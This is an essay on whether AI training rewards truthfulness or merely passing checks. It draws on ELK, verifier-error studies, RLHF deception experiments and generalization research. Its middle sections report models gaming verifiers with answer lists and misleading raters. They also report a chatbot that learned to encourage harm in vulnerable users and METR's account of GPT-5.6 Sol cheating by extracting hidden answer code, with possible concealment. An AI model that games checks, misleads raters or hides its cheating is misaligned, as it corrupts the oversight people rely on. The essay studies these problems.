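Scorzato tries to make a theory's length independent of language by limiting what the theory may treat as directly measurable. He requires a single direct measurement to give one unbroken range of values. A thermometer reading can be 20 degrees give or take one, but it can't be "about 20 or about 30". Suppose someone first sees an emerald so close to time t that they can't tell whether it was before or after. The result is one range in terms of green and blue, but it splits in terms of grue and bleen, because the same green stone is grue if it was first seen before t and bleen if it was first seen after. Grue is therefore not directly measurable, and a theory that uses it needs extra symbols to define it. Scorzato defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation, counting only formulations that are logically equivalent and give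 the same measurements with the same precision.

One of his examples comes close to restricted accuracy. According to a joke conspiracy theory, the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. The theorist has to hold that people lie less than 1% of the time, except for those who say they have lived in Bielefeld, who always lie. The theorist could hide the exception by inventing a word for everybody else. But to use that word throughout science, researchers would have to ask the respondents in every survey, on every subject, whether they had lived in Bielefeld, and existing records don't include the answer.

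"Tralse" seems to escape this objection, as it escaped Swinburne's, because anyone who has checked a claim already knows that it is checkable. "True" and "tralse" coincide on everything that people can measure, so Scorzato's condition gives no reason to call either one longer. Scorzato adopts a preference for concise theories as a working assumption and tests whether it matches the choices on which scientists broadly agree. He doesn't claim that concise theories are more likely to be true. His approach may well answer Goodman's question about which hypotheses people treat as legitimate, but the person asking about the birds wants to know how likely the number is to be right.

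### Whether shorter means more probable

Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, describes the razor as a family of principles that all treat simplicity as a virtue in a theory, and says the central question is when and why simplicity matters. He had already allowed, in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (2002), that the razor may have no global justification. Stephen Downes, a writer on education, quotes him as finding "no unconditional and presuppositionless justification" for it. On this view, preferring the simpler theory can still be right in a particular case, but for reasons specific to that case.

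Suppose two students hand in essays with the same twelve spelling mistakes. Copying is a simpler explanation than coincidence, but the teacher suspects copying because the match is very probable if one student copied the other and extremely improbable otherwise. We have no such reason to prefer uniform or restricted accuracy, since both make the source's record equally probable.

Sober also considers a justification that comes from prediction, in the framework that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike formulated in 1973. A theory with many adjustable parts can fit the accidents in a set of data and then predict badly, so a simpler theory that fits slightly worse may predict better. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proved a related result in 1984. Suppose that the truth is one of N hypotheses, and that a learner picks any hypothesis that fits m randomly drawn cases. The learner's choice will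 be wrong on at most a fraction ε of future cases, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

m = (1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

With 1,024 hypotheses, an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, the formula gives 231 cases. Ten bits are enough to label each of the 1,024 hypotheses. A larger class needs longer labels and more cases, so the result favors short descriptions.

This is about as close as mathematics comes to justifying the razor, but the proof assumes that future cases are drawn from the same pool as the sample, by the same random process. The theorem therefore covers a source's other checkable claims but not its uncheckable ones. Akaike's framework has a similar limit, since it concerns new data generated by the same process as the old.

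The remaining option is a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to state a hypothesis. Someone may adopt it as a convention, but it will then reflect only that convention unless short hypotheses of this type turn out true more often. Nobody can count how often hypotheses of uniform accuracy turn out true.

### What it takes to be right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *syntactic* simplicity, the number and complexity of hypotheses, from *ontological* simplicity, the number and complexity of the things they postulate. The hypothesis that a source is accurate everywhere is syntactically simple, because "it says what is true" is a short sentence. But the sentence is short only because the word "true" refers to all the facts without stating them. The source itself has to contain the facts, receive them from somewhere or work them out, so a short description of it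 doesn't show that it is simple.

Suppose we ask a source 1,000 yes-or-no questions, where each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and none follows from the others. The source needs 1,000 bits of information about the answers to get them all right, but it needs none to answer arbitrarily, since it could flip a coin. If we applied the halving prior to mechanisms instead of sentences, and the source had no outside supply of facts, the prior would favor arbitrary answers by a factor of 2^1000.

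This problem doesn't arise with emeralds. A green stone dug up in 2031 is no more complicated than a blue one would have been, so the green hypothesis has no hidden complexity. Uniform accuracy does, so restricted accuracy may have the simpler mechanism even though its description is longer.

Uniform accuracy adds no hidden complexity when the answers follow from something the source already has, as an unrecorded tide follows from the tide formula. To make the tide table arbitrary for unrecorded tides, its makers would need an extra rule listing which tides went unrecorded. Uniform accuracy is then simpler to state and requires a simpler mechanism.

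A preference for simple mechanisms therefore favours a boundary around what the mechanism can work out rather than what people can check. These boundaries differ greatly for the tide table, but they nearly coincide for a source that learned from the same documents people use to check it.

### A rule with no exceptions

The check-passing hypothesis is that a source says whatever a checker would accept. This single rule covers both checked and unchecked claims, so it needs no boundary between them. If asked for the date of a battle, the source gives the date in the archive, because a checker would accept it. If asked how many birds are over Paris, it gives a figure that sounds reasonable, because a checker would accept any such figure. "It says what a checker would accept" is a few words longer than "it says what is true", but it contains no exception, so a penalty on exceptions doesn't count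 against it.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study a choice between two rules of this sort in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. In their set-up, engineers train a model, the *predictor*, to forecast what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions, then search for actions whose forecasts look good. But some actions would tamper with the cameras, so that the footage looks fine whatever has happened.

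The report's running example is a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage still shows a diamond. But the predictor may represent the theft internally, because it needed to do so to forecast the footage correctly. To get that information out, the engineers train a second part, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They can train it only on scenes where people can tell the right answer.

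Two reporters would do equally well on those scenes. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor's state represents about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the footage. After a successful theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

This is almost the choice between uniform accuracy and check-passing, but the direct translator only has to translate facts the predictor already contains. The report therefore isolates a problem that would remain even if an AI system's internal state contained the right answer to every question anyone asked.

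Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares whether a system learns to report the truth or the questioner's beliefs to a coin flip, since training answers without mistakes fit both. The odds are probably not even, because a learning system's inductive bias, whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit its training data, will usually favour one of the two. Simplicity is an obvious candidate for that bias.

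*Prizes for ELK proposals*, a follow-up from the same organisation, sets out conditions under which the human simulator would be the simpler rule. It treats the predictor and the human as each having a *Bayes net*, a diagram of quantities in the world and the probabilities that connect them. In a person's net, the diamond's position affects what the camera shows. The human simulator has to translate only the observations from one net to the other, and then infers everything else within the human's net, as a person would. The direct translator has to translate the hidden quantities too. If the predictor describes the vault in terms that have no human counterpart, specifying which of its patterns mean "the diamond is in the vault" could take a very long description. The organisation calls this an *ontology mismatch*, and *ARC's first technical report* describes the mapping between an AI's model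 of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

The same way of counting bits applies here. Suppose the predictor has a million internal quantities and one of them records where the diamond is. Twenty bits are enough to point to it, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A description of how people draw conclusions from footage would be far longer, so the direct translator would be much simpler. If the predictor's internal quantities matched human concepts very poorly, the translation could run to thousands of pages, and the simulator would be simpler. A larger and stranger predictor can make the translation longer, but it doesn't lengthen the description of how people reason.

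For a particular network, the relevant length is how much each rule adds to what the network already contains. A language model has learned to predict human writing, so it already has much of what it would need to predict what a person would say. The simulator therefore adds less length to a language model than to a system trained only on camera footage. But human writing also describes the world in human terms, so learning from it should reduce the ontology mismatch and shorten the translation rule too. Considering the two rules in the abstract does not show which reduction is larger.

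The Alignment Research Center's later *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to favour the direct translator over the human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The idea is that a human simulator ignores most of that state, since it needs only the footage. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that would fit the footage, then answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary a great deal but are no better informed. When the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this randomised version is too. A source that worked this way would pass checks with only restricted accuracy. Asked about the birds, it would arbitrarily pick one of the numbers that a checker would find plausible.

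These arguments are weaker than they may seem. The Center looks for methods that would work in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if it can conceive of one way the proposal would fail, whether or not any real network would fail that way. The altered panda is some evidence that networks use features without human counterparts, at least for images, but it doesn't show how long a translation would be. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which describes a later project on the same problem, reports that the most common way to investigate what a model's internal state contains is still some variation on asking the model what it thinks. A model that has become a human simulator would give the answer the questioner already expected.

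### What networks find simple

For a neural network, the length of a rule in English matters less than how readily networks of that type come to compute it. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis measured this in very small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions.

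The researchers filled the networks with random numbers, without training them, and recorded which function each network computed. Some functions came up again and again, though the same one would practically never come up twice if all were equally likely. The frequent ones tended to be those whose strings a computer can compress, such as a string of all zeros. This is a strong bias, because compressible strings are rare. Fewer than 2^101 strings, less than one in 130 million of the total, have a description of 100 bits or less.

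In work published in 2025, Chris Mingard and colleagues asked whether this bias explains what networks learn. They treated each function's frequency in untrained networks as its prior probability and combined it with how well the function fits the training data. The result closely predicted which functions networks learned through ordinary training, which repeatedly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce errors. They could also weaken the bias by making the initial random numbers larger, which puts a network in a "chaotic" state where small changes in the input produce very different outputs.

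They trained networks on some of the input combinations and tested them on the rest. Networks with the usual bias towards simple functions predicted the unseen outputs well when the true function was simple and badly when it was complex. Networks in the chaotic state could fit the training cases but did badly on the unseen ones even when the true function was simple. The researchers concluded that the usual bias is just strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

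These results count against the most literal form of restricted accuracy. If a source is right on half of the inputs and arbitrary on the other half, its outputs are hard to compress, so a network biased towards simplicity would rarely learn them. It would instead give regular outputs on the unseen half. But those outputs are accurate only if the truth is regular in the same way, which is why the same networks failed on complex functions. Unrecorded tides follow the same pattern as recorded ones, but the number of birds over Paris at a particular noon follows no pattern that a network could have learned in enough detail, so the network would give a typical-looking number.

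The experiments don't settle the choice between truth and check-passing either. To compare the two rules in the same way, someone would have to write out the true answers to a large set of questions and the answers a checker would accept, then see which of the two strings networks produce more readily. This can't be done for uncheckable questions, because nobody can write out their true answers.

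Which rules are simple for a network also depends on the form of its inputs. For example, a network that has to tell whether a whole number is even needs only the last digit if the number is in binary, but it needs every digit if the number is in base three, because the number is then even exactly when the sum of its digits is even. The rule is the same, but it is much harder to find in base three. Similarly, whether "true" or "acceptable to a checker" is the easier rule for a language model depends on the features that its earlier layers pass to its later ones.

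Mingard and colleagues also started their networks from random numbers. A language model has usually learned from an enormous amount of human writing before its makers start grading its answers, so its bias at that stage comes from this writing as well as from its architecture. To find out which rule is simpler for such a model, researchers would have to measure its bias when grading starts.

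## Does training reward accuracy, or passing the check?

Engineers train a language model in stages, and each stage scores the model's output against a different standard. The standard may be a text, test or judgement that somebody produced. Each is a stand-in for the truth, so a high score shows only that the model matches the stand-in.

### What each stage scores

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model works through an enormous collection of text and predicts what comes next, one fragment at a time. The penalty for each fragment is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually followed. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 6.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. If a writer repeated a common misconception, the model gets a lower penalty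 by predicting the misconception than by predicting the truth. As *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes, models reproduce falsehoods that are common among people, which fits an objective with "no prior toward truth".

In the next stage, the makers collect examples of good answers and adjust the model to imitate them. The penalty works as before, but people have chosen the text. This stage needs no checker, so an example can cover any question, including the one about the birds over Paris. But an author who doesn't know the number can only show the model how to admit ignorance or make a number up.

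In the last stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An automatic test may compare an answer with a known solution, or run the model's program on a few inputs. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. It almost never gets this wrong, but it can't check whether the formal statement captures the intended question.

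Where no automatic test exists, people rate the answers. They are too slow to rate everything, so engineers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their ratings, and use its predictions as the score. Sometimes a language model does the rating from the start. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly raises the reward model's score, but raises correctness only to the extent that the three agree.

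### Counting the points

Suppose a model earns one point for each answer that a checker accepts, and the checker grades 1,000 answers.

| Source | Checker makes no mistakes | Checker rejects 3% of accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform accuracy | 1,000 | 970 |
| Restricted accuracy | 1,000 | 970 |
| Check-passing | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a perfect checker, all three get the same score. Uniform and restricted accuracy differ only on answers that nobody grades, so this score cannot favour either one however long training continues. Which one the model learns depends on what it learned in pretraining, on its inductive bias, and on how much capacity and computation it takes to be accurate more widely than the score requires.

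The right-hand column describes fallible raters. Suppose the raters are wrong about 30 of the 1,000 questions, such as whether people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. A check-passing source gives the answers the raters believe and keeps those 30 points. A uniformly accurate source loses them, and so does a source with restricted accuracy, because it is accurate wherever people check. The raters' mistakes therefore favour check-passing over both kinds of accuracy, which still score the same.

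The advantage depends on the mistakes being predictable. If raters reject 3% of answers because they sometimes press the wrong button, no source can predict which answers they will reject, and all three will average 970. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites experiments in which random errors in up to 15% of automatic checks did little damage, because such errors average out over training. But a set of tests that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time, so that error doesn't average out.

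A difference of thirty points in a thousand compounds because training applies it every round. As a crude model, suppose a system sometimes answers accurately and sometimes says whatever will pass the check, and each round of training multiplies the share of each behaviour by its average score. The odds then shift towards check-passing by a factor of 1/0.97 per round. If the two behaviours start out equally common, check-passing is about 21 times as common after 100 rounds. If pretraining had made accurate answers 100 times as common, check-passing would catch up after about 151 rounds. Accurate answers would therefore stay more common only if training stopped early enough.

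Checkers also accept some false answers. This makes no difference to a source that knows everything, since its accurate answers pass anyway. But suppose a model knows the answers to only 800 of the 1,000 questions. It scores 800 if it admits that it doesn't know the other 200, but 880 if it gives false answers that the checker accepts on 80 of them. Lenient checking therefore favours passing the check over accuracy on questions the model doesn't know the answer to, such as the one about the birds over Paris.

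Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that engineers can't find the false answers by studying the training record if the checker is their only source of information about correctness. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer, and compare a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same kind of record. Any alarm based on that record will go off as often in the first case as in the second. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing some correct answers.

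This is a harder version of Goodman's riddle, because people who examined emeralds could see that those emeralds were green, whereas engineers who have only the checker's verdicts don't know whether even the graded answers are true.

### Why accuracy might win anyway

People write down many true things that nobody can check. A diarist notes that she slept badly and dreamed about her sister. Pretraining penalizes a model for failing to predict that sentence in the same way as it does for failing to predict the boiling point of water. To predict diaries well, the model has to learn what people usually feel, do and remember, and much of that is also true of people whose diaries don't survive. Pretraining therefore rewards some knowledge of uncheckable matters as well as checkable ones.

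General knowledge may also be the most efficient way to score well in the later stages. Learning to add takes far less capacity than storing a million graded sums and, like the tide formula, covers cases that nobody has graded. The same is true, less neatly, of history. A model that has learned how medieval monasteries fed themselves will do better on graded questions about well-documented monasteries and on ungraded questions about one whose records burned.

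This helps only where the facts follow a pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse facts that don't, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Their result applies to models that are *calibrated*, meaning roughly that their probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because overconfidence and underconfidence both increase the penalty. If asked for the number of birds over Paris, a calibrated model would spread its probability over many plausible numbers, so any single number it gave would almost certainly be wrong.

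### Automatic checkers in practice

Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then repeated the training, but this time they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers for full correctness and used the results to steer the model away from errors. With the audits, 95.2% of its answers were correct.

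The task was designed to make cheating easy, so it shows how far a model can drift, not how often it will. The simpler simulations show more about what decides the outcome. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose with the score. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. All three cases used the same checker and differed only in the starting behaviour.

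Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a shortcut that looks much like grue. They gave models descriptions of trains, labeled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule that explains the difference. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the answers: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on. An ordinary checker tests the rule only on the trains in the question, so it accepts the list. Like Scheffler's list of named emeralds, this answer fits every examined case but doesn't help with the next one. The researchers detected the shortcut by renaming the trains, which breaks a list but not a real rule.

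Models trained on automatically checked answers, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, produced such lists, while models without that training, such as GPT-4o, produced none. Together, the models produced 40 lists on the ten easier levels of the puzzle and 458 on the ten harder levels. A smaller version of GPT-5 produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. These models differ in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model that differed only in the checker. With the ordinary checker, the model's score exceeded its score on renamed trains by a growing margin. With a checker that renamed the trains, the margin stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the checker caused the lists, though it all comes from one type of logic puzzle.

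Zhang found much less damage in a more ordinary setting. The experiment trained small models to write programs for 250 tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or roughly a hundred extra tests per task. In the main model's training, 2,821 programs earned rewards by passing the original tests but failed the extra ones, and about 48% of these contained genuine errors. Yet on new tasks, the models trained on the original tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind those trained on the extra tests. The rate of wrongly accepted programs was as high in the first steps as later, and the models had already produced the same wrong outputs before reinforcement learning began. Zhang concludes that the evidence fits training selecting mistakes the models already made, and doesn't suggest that they learned to exploit the tests. The experiment covered only 400 training steps on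 small models, and Zhang claims nothing beyond that scale.

These results probably differ because the shortcuts were easier to take in some tasks than in others. The digit task supplied a wrong answer that was sure to pass, and on the harder train puzzles a list was much easier to produce than a rule. In Zhang's tasks, nothing made it easier to write a wrong program that passed three tests than to write a correct one.

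### People as checkers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human ratings can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, although correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% in programming.

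Later work has weakened this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that, for about 86–88% of the questions, the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the stories. They repaired one of the three set-ups, which included switching to a newer model, and accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead those people.

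The faulty set-up is still instructive, because the model was in much the same position as a source asked about the birds over Paris. The model usually couldn't find the right answer and its grader couldn't recognise one, so training could reward only answers that sounded right. When both could see the story, being accurate became a better way to get a high score. This lesson is tentative, though, because Chandna and colleagues also gave the newer model the shortened stories, and its accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the score rose.

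Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on approval from users instead of paid raters. In one experiment, a chatbot talked with simulated users about their personal problems, and the users rated its replies. Most rated sensibly, but 2% approved when the chatbot encouraged them to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. The trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

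A model can therefore learn to behave differently depending on signs of who will judge it. Restricted accuracy requires a similar distinction, between questions that look checkable and those that don't. A language model played the users in this study, so the study doesn't show how often real users would have the same effect. But Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the study, say that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

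### Points for guessing

Kalai and colleagues describe another way scoring can favour answers that have little connection to the facts. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know" and sometimes scores higher. If a model has no information about a person's birthday, naming a random day gives it about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten widely used tests that the researchers examined score this way. They argue that tuning models to do well on such tests may teach them to bluff.

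They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

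Nobody can apply this penalty to a guess about the number of birds over Paris, because nobody can show that a particular number is wrong. A rater could still give credit for "I don't know". Without that credit, a model that has learned to guess whenever it is unsure will probably give a number. Such a model could end up with restricted accuracy without distinguishing checkable claims from uncheckable ones. It would always give its best guess, which would usually be right where the training text was informative and arbitrary otherwise.

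### What counts as a success

A system's measured ability can also depend on how people score answers that pass by the wrong route. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

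METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
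| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. A scorer that missed the cheating would have reported the highest figure. The results don't show that training caused the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

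METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to see. It would be more worried if a future model appeared to cheat far less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record would fit a model that hid its cheating just as well as one that had stopped cheating.

### When the check explains the accuracy

An explanation of why a trained model is accurate may have to mention grading, whereas an explanation of why emeralds are green doesn't have to mention who examined them. Suppose a model used to make many mistakes about drug dosages, and its makers graded its answers on dosages until the mistakes became rare, but nobody graded what it said about daily life in a village that left no records. "Accurate on the kinds of question that people graded" would then describe something that training had produced, just as "red if boiled" describes lobsters. Grading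 would be a confounder in Godfrey-Smith's sense. In such a case, restricted accuracy is an ordinary causal hypothesis, and dismissing it as a philosopher's invention overlooks how the model became accurate.

Grading can also produce accuracy that extends well beyond the graded questions, as when a model learns to add. It matters whether grading taught the model a method that works on other questions or only habits that satisfied the graders, but both may earn the same score. Finding out which one the model learned is easier than solving Goodman's original problem, because people could still check many of the questions they didn't grade.

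## Does what models learn on checked cases carry over to unchecked ones?

Researchers can study this by treating some checkable questions as if nobody could check them. They train a model on one range of questions and use the answers to another range only to score the model at the end. Grading can't directly explain a good score on the second range, because nobody graded the model's answers there during training.

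### From easy questions to hard ones

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied how well a model answers hard questions after learning only from easy ones, an ability they call *easy-to-hard generalization*. They used four public collections: science questions for grades 3 to 8, science and mathematics questions at high-school and college level, arithmetic word problems, and general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts. They measured difficulty in several ways, including school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps in the solution.

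Three versions of each model took the same hard test. One had seen no worked examples, one had seen easy examples and one had seen hard examples. The researchers measured carry-over by the *supervision gap recovered*:

(accuracy after easy examples − accuracy after none) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy after none)

Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones. The easy examples recover 8 of the 10 points, or 80% of the gap.

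In Hase and colleagues' experiments, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. With their main model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, eight or ten easy examples in the prompt were enough. So few examples can't teach much college physics, and the researchers think the examples mainly draw out knowledge the model already had from pretraining. They suggest that the model may represent whether a statement is true in much the same way across subjects and difficulty levels, and that the examples lead it to answer on that basis. If so, a few graded answers could make a model truthful about everything it knows.

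The ratio compares one kind of training with another, so it can be high for a model that is usually wrong. For example, a model that scores 30% without examples and 35% after either kind of training has recovered the whole gap. Carry-over also weakened as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, and examples from third-grade science recovered 57%.

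Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, ran a similar test on competition mathematics problems, which are graded into five levels of difficulty. They trained models using solutions only for levels 1 to 3, then tested them on 500 problems from all five. Some models were *generators*, which write solutions, and others were *evaluators*, which score them. A generator with 34 billion parameters solved 32.2% of the test problems after training on the easier levels and 35.4% after training on all five.

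The evaluators carried over better. When an evaluator trained on easy problems helped to choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem, accuracy reached 52.5%. Taking the most common answer among 256 attempts, without an evaluator, gave at most 46.0%. Sun and colleagues didn't report a ratio like Hase's, because training on easy problems sometimes beat training on all levels. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes that a model could grade answers that people can't. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a hard solution uses the same sort of steps as an easy one.

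Later work has been less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured how hard each question is for language models instead of for people. They took the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks and fitted a formula that psychologists use for school tests:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is three units higher has about a 95% chance. The researchers sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine.

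Training on one group sometimes helped with neighbouring groups, but the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and training could even make the model less accurate. On one benchmark, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at the easy ones. Kordi and colleagues found similar patterns in seven models and conclude that Hase, Sun and others may have overestimated carry-over. However, Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of hard training a model can get from easy training, while Kordi and colleagues measured whether training at one difficulty level helps at all at another. Kordi and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for larger models with more existing ability for training to draw out.

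Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty often had little to do with how hard a question was for models. In one set of mathematics problems, those with more reasoning steps were harder for models (a correlation of 0.49), but in another the relation was slightly negative (−0.08). What people can check also depends on human abilities, so a claim they can't check may be no harder for a model than one they can, and a claim they can check easily may be too hard for it.

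Whether training carries over to a new question can depend more on the question's form than on its difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested models on harder problems in the same form and on the same kind of procedure in a different form. Most training methods improved performance on the harder problems, but performance on the different form barely improved or got worse until the researchers changed the order of the training data. Questions about unrecorded events may well differ in form from the questions that people grade.

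### Weak supervisors and strong students

The easy-to-hard experiments train models on correct answers that cover only part of the range. Another design covers the whole range with answers that are often wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to imitate a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then *fine-tuned* (further trained) a much larger pretrained model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers to get a ceiling for comparison.

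They measured carry-over by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it. The table shows results for models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
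|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | over 20% with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | close to zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were closer in size | training a series of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% | further training on text without labels |

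Rewarding confidence means adding a term to the training penalty that favours the student's confident predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. When the weakest supervisor trained the strongest student, this raised the median for the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

A student that outperforms its supervisor has learned something closer to the truth than to the labels. This bears on whether models learn to be accurate or to pass checks, because a student that learned to pass checks here would copy its supervisor's mistakes. The students did copy some of them. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that a student fitted to the weak labels with unlimited data should imitate the supervisor perfectly.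 However, larger students copied the errors less than smaller ones.

The result may not transfer to human supervisors. A future model will probably be good at predicting people, since it learns from human writing, but the students in these experiments may not have had an easy way to predict a smaller model's errors. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that the experiments may have made it artificially easy for students to avoid imitating their supervisors. What the students learned also carried over least well on the preference task, which most resembles how companies grade chatbots.

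*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains that a student that scores 60% could learn from a teacher that scores 70% and end up at 75% because the two may know different things. This gives no reason to expect a gain where neither model knows anything, as with the number of birds over Paris.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) found that strong models trained on a weak model's attempts also consistently beat the weak model in interactive tasks, where a model takes a series of actions. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analysed three strategies of this kind and found that none met its criteria for success. For example, brief training on weak labels was not *consistent*, meaning that the result need not approach the true answer even as the data grow without limit. The paper proposes a method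 that does better in theory but is impractical. So a student often improves on its supervisor, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the truth.

### Narrow training and broad change

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published had not expected it. Turner and colleagues produced the same kind of change with new sets of narrowly harmful training data.

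These experiments can show whether a network learns a general rule or a restricted one. Suppose the training data consist of dangerous answers to medical questions. The rules "give dangerous answers" and "give dangerous answers to medical questions, and good answers to everything else" fit the data equally well. Researchers can tell which rule the model learned by asking it about cooking, but they have no such test for the two hypotheses about a source's uncheckable claims.

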